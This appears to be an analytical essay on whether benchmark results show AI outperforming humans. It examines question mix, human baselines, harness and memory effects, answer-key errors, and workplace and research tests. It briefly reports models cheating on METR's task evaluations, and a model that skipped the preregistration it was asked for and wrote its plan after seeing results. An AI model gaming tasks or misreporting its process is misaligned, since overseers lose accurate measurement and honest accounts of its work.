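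Some people extend the argument to GPT-4. It learned to predict all tokens, interesting or not, yet it rivalled people on the questions they care about most. Proponents infer that it must be further ahead in other areas, and may already have been more intelligent than people overall. One objection is that such a system should have produced recognisable works of genius. Proponents reply that we might not recognise genius in areas we neither understand nor care about. That is possible, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test. GPT-4's developers also trained it further to give answers that people wanted, so its results on human questions were not just a by-product of predicting text.

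### Is intelligence only a human way of seeing?

A more radical view is that no test could measure intelligence fairly, because intelligence doesn't exist in nature. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, argue that "intelligence" is a label for a mixture of abilities that helped our ancestors survive. People who noticed a neighbour's clever way of escaping a leopard could copy it, so we evolved to pay attention to surprising solutions. Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but appears only to someone in the right position, with eyes like ours.

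On this account, we call an animal or a machine intelligent when it surprises us, and stop once we can predict what it will do. A ground squirrel seems clever when it rubs chewed snakeskin on its fur to disguise its scent, but stupid when it freezes in front of a car, although freezing usually protects squirrels from predators. Chess stopped counting as a mark of "true" intelligence after computers mastered it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has made the same complaint about machines, according to Scientific American. If Desmond and Haslam are right, asking whether AI is smarter than humans mostly means asking how much its successes resemble ours.

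Their account explains why people keep changing their minds about what counts as intelligence, but the abilities themselves do not depend on an observer. In one of their own examples, some jumping spiders can plan a route to their prey and follow that route even after losing sight of the prey. As Desmond and Haslam acknowledge, the spiders were doing this long before it surprised any biologist. A chess program that beats every human player will go on doing so whether or not we call it intelligent. And if octopuses and mammals evolved the same ability separately, that ability is hard to dismiss as a human projection.

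Desmond and Haslam are more convincing when they warn against assuming that abilities which go together in people must go together elsewhere. A sea otter that uses tools may not be able to count or plan ahead. The same caution applies to language models. Fluent speech is good evidence that a person can plan dinner and then cook it, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot can do either.

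## When does beating the human score mean being better than humans?

An AI system that beats the human score on a benchmark has outscored particular people on particular questions, under the conditions of that test. It is better than humans at the underlying ability only if the result would hold under reasonable changes to the questions, the people and the conditions. Researchers choose the tasks, recruit, pay and instruct the people, decide what time and tools each side gets, and score and average the answers. Any of these choices can bias the result towards either side.

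### The mix of questions

Suppose a test contains recall questions, which ask for known facts and methods, and novel questions, which require a new idea. An AI system answers 95% of the recall questions and 30% of the novel ones. People answer 60% and 80%. If r is the share of recall questions, the overall scores are:

AI: 95r + 30(1 − r) = 30 + 65r

People: 60r + 80(1 − r) = 80 − 20r

The two are equal when 85r = 50, so the AI wins if recall questions make up more than about 59% of the test.

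| Share of recall questions | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 76% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 59% | 68% | 68% |
| 80% | 82% | 64% |

The AI and the people have the same abilities in every row, so the designer's choice of questions decides which looks superior. A designer who wants the test to represent a particular job can copy that job's mix of problems. For a broad ability such as "reasoning", no mix is obviously right. *The Benchmark Trap* cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they were measuring or no definition at all.

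If the AI is ahead of the human group on both kinds of question, it wins under any mix. That would be the case if it answered 85% of the novel questions correctly. Publishing the two scores separately lets readers check whether the AI is ahead on both, which they can't tell from an average.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* points out that real language tests combine easy and hard questions in much the same way. BART, an early language model, is an extreme case. On one set of general-knowledge questions, its accuracy was 76% when it had seen the question in training, but below 2% when it had seen neither the question nor the answer. Its overall score therefore depended almost entirely on how many test questions were repeated from its training data.

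### Questions chosen because AI fails them

Designers can also bias a test against AI. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, excludes proposed questions that the leading models of the time could answer in testing. This kept the exam hard, but makes the early scores a poor guide to how AI compared with people.

If an AI system can answer 600 of 1,000 questions and a group of people can answer 500, the AI is ahead. Suppose the test's designers then discard the 600 questions the AI answered correctly. If the people's correct answers were spread evenly over the original 1,000, they can answer 200 of the remaining 400, so they score 50% and the AI scores zero. In practice, questions an AI gets wrong are often harder for people too, so the human score would probably fall below 50%, though not to zero.

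This effect is weaker for models that the designers did not use for filtering, but those models may share weaknesses with the ones they did use. Scores on an exam built this way also start near zero, which makes later progress look more dramatic than it would on the unfiltered pool of questions.

Other benchmarks use similar methods. BIG-Bench Hard contains tasks on which earlier models scored below the human average. According to *BYOB*, a newsletter article on benchmarks, models now score almost perfectly on many of them. In adversarial testing, people study a model's answers and write new questions that exploit its weaknesses. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* supports this as a way to keep tests challenging, but warns that the question-writers may focus on a few weaknesses and include too many rare cases.

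Designers can also select questions in favour of people, as ARC-AGI-2 did by dropping puzzles that fewer than two people had solved. Both kinds of filtering are reasonable for finding out what AI cannot yet do, but not for estimating how AI compares with people across a whole ability.

A high score on Humanity's Last Exam is also hard to compare with any one person's. Its makers say high accuracy would demonstrate "expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions", but the questions come from so many fields that no expert could answer most of them. An AI system could therefore beat every individual on the whole exam and still score lower than specialists on questions in their own fields.

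### The choice of people

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test-takers. The Uniform Bar Exam has 400 points, half for multiple-choice questions and half for essays, and GPT-4 reportedly scored 298. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, took that score as given and examined which test-takers it beat.

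The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. The likeliest source of OpenAI's figure is a chart from Illinois for the February exam, which most people take because they failed in July. Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and only 284 first-time candidates in February 2021, for example. Martínez compared GPT-4 with other groups as well:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
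|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez estimates that 62% of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4 and that 31% scored below the usual pass mark of 270. So 69% passed, and the candidates who passed but scored below GPT-4 were 31% of the total (62% minus 31%), or 45% of those who passed. His abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which his table lists for a slightly higher score of 300.

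These estimates assume, among other things, that scores follow a bell curve. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected Martínez's lower figure. But he is clearly right that a February percentile exaggerates how GPT-4 compares with candidates in general. Of the other groups, all candidates are a sensible comparison for someone asking how hard the exam is, while those who passed are a better one for someone thinking of replacing a lawyer, though exam scores may not predict legal work.

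Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part and got 75.6% accuracy, almost the same as the original researchers' 75.7%. The essay score is less reliable. The original graders were lawyers, but the researchers did not report that the graders used the official marking guide or had any training in marking the exam. At first, the graders also knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

### Pay, instructions and sample size

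By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the leaderboard for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* traced where that baseline came from. For one reading task, researchers had hired 2,257 online workers at an average of $3.60 an hour. People scored 91.7 on that task, and the best of the five leading systems scored 96.4. Workers on six other tasks were paid $23.75 an hour, and only those who did at least as well as the median in a training round could continue.

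Low pay may have led people to rush and score below their ability, but nobody repeated the low-paid task at higher pay to check. Screening out weaker workers, on the other hand, raises the human score above a typical person's. A baseline that combines these tasks therefore doesn't describe any one kind of person.

Careless mistakes by people also complicate the comparison. They should count when we compare who would do a tedious job more reliably, since machines don't get bored, but a comparison of ability should give the people being tested good reason to try.

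Instructions can affect both human and AI scores. In a SuperGLUE task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human testers scored 80% without a list of the distinctions between meanings that the answer key relied on. GPT-4 correctly answered 70.9% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions when Martínez simply asked it to answer each one, and 79.5% when he told it that it was taking the bar exam and gave it worked examples. That increase raised it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd on this part of the exam among first-time candidates who passed.

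The human scores on most SuperGLUE tasks also came from only part of the test, while systems answered all of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the human score of 89.0 came from 100 questions, about 3% of the test. A score of 89% on 100 randomly chosen questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4, so people might have matched it on the full test.

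### Memory and tools

A harness is the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test. Changing it can alter a score more than changing the model does. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

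The two setups differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarised long conversations instead of losing the oldest parts.

OpenAI had already tested these two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness showed Sol a record of its moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. When it could remember its reasoning, it spent less time on each move and learned better as it played.

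With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. Comparisons between models can therefore be very misleading when the harnesses differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used a different harness for each. With the Standard harness for both, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%.

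ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The match is still imperfect, because Astra could write summaries and the human testers had no scratch pad. In a third setup, Astra could also write and run its own code, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

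Exams have a similar problem. Candidates sit the bar exam without books, but Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes it with the books open because it retains so much of its training text. Candidates also rely on what they have memorised, however. Comparing their scores is fair if the exam is meant to measure what each can produce, but less fair if it is meant to measure reasoning without a vast store of knowledge.

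### Scoring and averaging

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the share of games a player finishes and on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to their skill at puzzles. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed that level.

Leaving out people who failed makes the baseline harder to match. Half of the people who complete a level take at least the median number of actions, and others never complete it. OpenAI estimates from the official records of the human games that the average tester scored 48%. Astra's 62.7% may therefore be above the average person's score, even though ARC Prize correctly states that people can solve 100% of the games. The two scores come from different sets of games, so the comparison is approximate, and OpenAI has an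 interest in a low human score.

The evidence is much stronger with the Provider Adapter. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. A modest change to the baseline would not reverse that result, so it is good evidence that Astra learns this kind of game in fewer moves than a typical person. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-like general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

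Comparing money instead of moves could give a different answer. That run cost $17,332. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have covered about 1,350 human attempts.

The way researchers combine human answers also matters. Suppose five people each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average score is 80%, but the majority answer is right 94% of the time, because three or more of them are seldom wrong on the same question. An AI system that scored 90% would be superhuman by the first measure but not by the second. People tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote helps less in practice than in this example. SuperGLUE used averages for one task and majority votes for most of the others.

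Answer formats can also affect scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings of models with those from an earlier project, HELM. The rankings agreed fairly well on ten benchmarks (average correlation 0.74) but much less on four that required answers in an exact form (0.25). HELM had given the models sample answers to follow, which probably explains much of the difference. Only three models appeared in both projects, though, so even one pair swapping places had a large effect on these correlations.

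Scoring is especially difficult when a model cheats. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that METR estimated the length of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours of human work when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

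### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key penalises anyone who gives the right answer. In one SuperGLUE question about what changes an object's motion, the key marked "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false. People can't guess such an error, but a system can sometimes learn the question writers' habits. For example, if the writers often used negative words to create contradictions, a system could look for those words without understanding the sentences.

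Even expert-written benchmarks can have many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The version released that June addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and removed another seven. If the original answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which corresponds to missing one problem.

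OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and *The Benchmark Trap* criticises OpenAI and Epoch AI for not disclosing this until OpenAI announced a strong result on it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on earlier models, states that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in use and their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. GPT-5 Pro had solved eight problems by then, five of them from the withheld set, so it did no better on the problems OpenAI could see. Astra missed only one problem in total, so if Epoch still withholds part of the set, Astra must have solved nearly all of that part too. Access to the answers is therefore unlikely to explain its score.

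Calling the result superhuman still requires a human score to compare it with. Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem would take a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest ones several days. A single mathematician would probably struggle with most problems outside their own branch, so Astra very likely beats any individual across the set, but not necessarily mathematicians as a group, who wrote the problems and their solutions.

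Errors in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, pushed scores in both directions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones its best model could not solve consistently. In at least 59.4% of these, the automatic tests had flaws that could reject a correct solution, which makes models look worse than they are. These flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest.

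OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce original fixes from memory. *BYOB* reports that they needed only a problem's identification number and a brief hint, and that they recalled comments and variable names that appear nowhere in the problem description. Memorised fixes make models look better than they are, and they also pass the faulty tests. The score alone doesn't show which effect was larger.

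OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July after finding that roughly 30% of its tasks were also broken. According to Notes from the Circus, the best models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%. Models must therefore have passed some of them, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or because the models already knew the expected answers.

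### Reporting how researchers tested people

The simplest remedy is for researchers to publish how they obtained the human score. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* recommends reporting how many people took part, their backgrounds, pay and training, and how the researchers combined the answers. It also recommends releasing each person's answers, so that others can recalculate the human score as an average, a majority vote or the best individual's result.

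*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, has similar requirements. Developers should report:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them;
- the resources people could use and the other conditions of the test;
- any differences between the human test and the AI test;
- the human results, with a reason if the summary differs from the one used for the AI.

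Under the standard, developers who did not test people should explain why and provide another point of comparison, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three leading AI developers with the standard. All three developers included some of the recommended details, but they reported many inconsistently and a few not at all.

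Fuller reporting would have made the bar exam claim easy to check, because OpenAI would have had to name its comparison group. But it can't fix a poor baseline. If the only people tested were ten graduate students, readers would know not to treat them as typical, but they still wouldn't know how typical people would have done.

### Scales based on the world's population

A more ambitious remedy is to use the scales proposed by Romero and colleagues, which avoid the problem of the question mix by comparing AI with the world's population one ability at a time. The AI in the opening example would rank above most people at recall and below most people at solving novel problems, and there would be no need to declare an overall winner.

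The researchers build the scales in four steps:

1. They collect text-only questions for which the share of people who answered correctly is known. The sources include international school tests and a public set of reasoning puzzles called ICAR.
2. A language model rates how much each question demands of each ability.
3. Language models estimate what share of the world's population would answer the question correctly, given who originally took it and how well they did.
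4. For each ability, the researchers select the questions on which it is the main difficulty, and measure how quickly the estimated share falls from one level to the next.

The last step estimates the base B of each scale, which is how many times rarer each level is than the one below. B was originally assumed to be 10 for every scale, but the estimates range from about 32 for volume (the amount of material a question involves) to close to 1 for comprehension, with knowledge at 5.1. About one person in 130 therefore reaches level 3 in knowledge, compared with about one in 33,000 in volume. An AI system at level 3 in both would be far more exceptional in volume, although the original scales would have made it look equally strong in each. A base near 1 means that questions rated as more demanding were hardly any harder for people, so the comprehension scale cannot yet separate human-level ability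 from anything higher.

To check the third step, the researchers gave language models the results of one group, such as women or younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the smaller group gave an error of about 7 points. On TIMSS, an international school test, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. The predictions also correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the smaller groups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83.

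On TIMSS, the language models seem to have made the estimates worse, at least in how they ordered the questions by difficulty. This is a serious weakness because TIMSS is taken in dozens of countries, which makes it much closer to the real task of estimating how the whole world would do. Separate, human-based scales are a sound idea, but the current numbers are too uncertain to show whether an AI system is slightly above or below people in general.

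### What benchmarks can reliably show

Moritz Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring them. Image classifiers that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image datasets. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from messy web data, and the main ImageNet-era designs ranked in the same order when trained on it from scratch. But accuracy figures changed from one dataset to another, even when the datasets were similar.

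FrontierMath followed this pattern when Epoch corrected it. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. The corrections would have had little effect on a choice between models, but they could have made a model appear "superhuman" against a fixed human score without any change in the model.

Claims of superhuman performance therefore rely on the part of a benchmark that Hardt considers less dependable. Treating people as one more entry in the ranking does not solve this problem. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving AI tests made for humans, notes that rankings are stable only when all the models have learned from the same data. People and language models have learned from very different experience, so the stable rankings of the ImageNet era give little reason to expect people and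 machines to rank in the same order on a new test.

Even rankings of language models are less reliable than the older rankings, because nobody outside the companies knows what the models have seen in training. A weaker model may rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. A comparison with people would similarly let them practise first, as the octopuses did before their mirror test, although it's hard to say how much human practice would match a given amount of training.

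Combining tasks creates another difficulty, because adding weaker models can change which of two stronger models ranks higher. Suppose a benchmark ranks models A and B by their average position on three tasks. A wins the first two tasks and B wins the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weaker models are added that finish behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third, A falls to fourth on the third task and its average becomes 2. B's average is still 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt argues that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive a combined ranking becomes to irrelevant changes like this. Covering more kinds of intelligence, as some critics want, would therefore make the overall ranking less stable, which is a good reason to publish results for each ability separately.

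Hardt's last concern is that people may become unable to check models' answers as the models overtake them. Models could judge one another, but they tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias using a few answers that people have checked. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

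## Do high scores carry over to work outside the test?

High scores carry over to some kinds of work outside the test but not to others. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved, and have raised more money in conversation than professional fundraisers. But the best systems fail most long professional assignments, including nearly all of those in law and finance. A person with the same exam results would probably do much better on these assignments.

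### What an exam score predicts

Universities select students by exam marks because they expect them to predict later success, as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* points out. This works fairly well because people's abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who passes a law exam has usually also learned to read a long contract, notice what is missing from it and ask the client about it, even if the exam tests none of this.

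A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, which can depend on the kind of test-taker. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* imagines giving a well-designed human intelligence test to a dog. The dog would score zero because it can't read or write, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. With AI, a test can also overstate ability. Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that exams for people rest on unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised thousands of books.

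The same mark can therefore be stronger evidence about a person than about a machine. Suppose half of all candidates have the wider ability that an exam is meant to detect, and 90% of those candidates pass. If only 5% of the others pass, the chance that a successful candidate has the ability is:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) = 95%

If half of the others can pass by recalling similar questions, the chance falls to:

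0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50) = 64%

The exam and the answers are the same in both cases. The only difference is how easily a candidate can pass without the ability.

The correlations between AI benchmarks don't show whether high scores carry over to jobs, because most tests differ from jobs in similar ways. On a test, somebody has already stated the problem, supplied the relevant material and decided what counts as a correct answer.

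### How a model can solve hard puzzles and fail easy ones

The choice of training data can be enough to produce a jagged profile. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. He did this in three steps:

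1. He invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of a sentence describe the starting board, each later symbol names the next tile to move, and the full stop means that the puzzle is solved.
2. He generated a million random boards and used a conventional program to solve them, which gave him a million sentences.
3. He trained a model with the same basic architecture as ChatGPT to predict the next symbol. It never saw any other text.

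To play, the model receives a board and repeatedly adds the symbol it rates most probable. It solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It could not have done this by memorising answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. The model made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

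The model failed on easy boards because it was trained on random ones, which are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of completion, so the model's million training sentences probably included none that began with an easy board. All of them ended with one, because every solution passes through a board that is one move from completion. The model also made that last move correctly thousands of times during testing, but it failed when the same board came at the start of a sentence, a difference that would not matter to a person.

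Ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed this weakness. A test of 3,000 random boards has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a board within 20 moves of completion. The 99.9% score was accurate for random boards, but anyone who took it as a measure of overall ability at the 15 puzzle would have been wrong about the easiest boards. Testers seldom check easy cases, because people who can solve hard versions of a problem can nearly always solve easy ones.

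The experiment shows that a task that is easy for a person can be unfamiliar to a model. It does not show that large language models have similar gaps, because they learn from far more varied text. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix the model in the experiment, but the developers of a general system can't list every unusual case in advance.

Developers' priorities also affect which tasks AI models do well. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, it is unsurprising that two leading models of 2025 usually beat people at software development, because AI developers have focused on automating their own jobs.

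### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI, and that benchmark scores rarely predict what an AI system can do in the real world. In several of her examples, a system got the right answers in a way that would not carry over. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests it had seen the earlier problems. An image classifier identified malignant skin lesions very accurately, but it relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because photographs of malignant lesions often did.

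Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185. Every model tested did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

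Psychologists who study babies and animals have long had to rule out misleading successes of this kind. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a podcast episode with Mitchell, describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans was responding to tiny movements by people who knew the answer, and he failed when the questioner didn't know it. Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt similar controls.

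Her examples show that a high score can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens with the newest models, because GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the study of skin lesions is from 2018. Her claim about similar skills also needs qualifying. Across models, scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, though this reveals little about how a model compares with people.

### Office work

Tests based on real assignments come closer to what an employer wants to know. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each requires a finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, came close to matching the professionals. OpenAI later reported a GDPval score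 of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, according to the newsletter TheWhiteBox.

Some of this success may be due to presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint presentations and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text. OpenAI did not explain the difference. The Decoder suspects that neat layouts impressed the graders even when the content was no better. If so, GDPval partly measures how good the work looks. But the tasks varied with the format, so the plain-text tasks may have been harder for AI.

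GDPval also gives the model all the information it needs. Transformer noted that models seemed to do worse in occupations that require working out what a client really wants or making judgements based on more than data.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, built a benchmark called GDPx to test models without that help. It published the first results on 2 November 2026. Under30CEO describes a finance task based on an invented deal, in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million and the model must find the facts it needs among roughly 2,000 files. The usual time limit is eight hours. According to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, the overall score is an average of three attempts across 11 equally weighted fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) gives these results for the leading models:

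| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 |

Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Claude Opus 5.5 must therefore have averaged about 15% in the other nine fields.

The tasks came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies. These firms may know professional work well, but they have a commercial interest in tasks that expose AI models' weaknesses, because AI companies will pay for data to correct them. SemiAnalysis says it accepted only partners whose work passed its quality checks on the first attempt.

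A score of 12% is also hard to interpret. Safety filters blocked both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so we can't tell whether the models could have done them. Astra would lead if the averages left out those fields. Some fields mark work as pass or fail, so a low score can include work that was nearly right. To know how far the models are behind people, we would also need scores from professionals on the same tasks under the same conditions.

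The results also went out of date within weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a substantial lead later in November, mainly through gains in scientific fields. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment tests, while the previous best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 9.3%. Much of that gain came from asking permission before acting and keeping personal data private. The 11 fields are weighted equally, so the alignment tests alone put Astra 2.6 points ahead of Fable 5.2 overall. An employer would value such conduct, but it's quite different from skill at chip design.

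Other evidence on legal work looks more favourable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal AI company, compared its approach to that of a discerning lawyer, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Two months later, the model scored zero in law on GDPx. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the newer model more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on a different legal test, Harvey LAB-AA. A submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on that test's main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's claim is compatible with very low scores on GDPx, because a model that doubled a pass rate of 5% would still fail nine times out of ten.

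Managing a business is harder still, because mistakes may take weeks to show up. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes CEO-Bench, in which Princeton researchers had AI agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each agent started with $1 million and no customers. It set prices, bought advertising and negotiated with clients, but could judge customer satisfaction only from cancellations and complaints. Most models went bankrupt. A simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, did better than nearly all of them, so the game was winnable.

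### Research

Research tests whether a system can do work when nobody can specify the right result in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have found the answers in their training data. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are very little evidence, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else tackles their own question.

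Ethan Mollick had a more encouraging but broadly similar experience with Claude Fable 5.2. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he describes asking it to find an unsolved problem in entrepreneurship research and write a paper about it. The model chose to study company registration fees, and estimated that registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1 and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests the extra companies did little business.

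Mollick thought the research design was clever and, on a first reading, that the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. But he had asked the model to preregister its plan, and it didn't; it wrote parts of the plan after seeing earlier results. The paper also grew to 182 pages, because the model added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. He judged the paper unpublishable in that form. He had spent less than an hour on it, and thought a person would have needed months.

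### Evidence that the ability is real

Some successes are hard to dismiss as memorisation. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of OpenAI's Astra models solved two of them (3%) in a run with a fixed budget. People had solved none, because only unsolved problems qualified for the set. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, excluded questions that AI could answer. A very capable model could therefore still score low on the Erdős set, but its score can't show that it is better than mathematicians, who had already solved many of Erdős's other problems. The two solutions do show that a model can sometimes find a proof that it could not have copied, unless one had been published and forgotten.

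Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations directly measure a fundraiser's success, so we don't have to infer it from a related test. The findings are also evidence against the idea that AI beats people only at technical tasks with a clear right answer.

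In his most impressive test, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed. The model worked out how to operate the lights and joystick from the code of the keyboard's two control apps, and it wrote six playable games on its first attempt. This is a single demonstration chosen by an enthusiastic user, but it required the model to find its own information, as the GDPx tasks do.

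### Has AI reached general intelligence?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature in early 2026 that current AI models have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises their case. They describe general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They accept that there is no exact threshold, but think we can recognise clear cases. People have general intelligence, while a pocket calculator does not, despite its superhuman arithmetic. We judge other people by their behaviour and conversation without looking inside their heads, and the four researchers think we should judge machines the same way. By that standard, they argue, current models have already shown more than we demand of any individual person.

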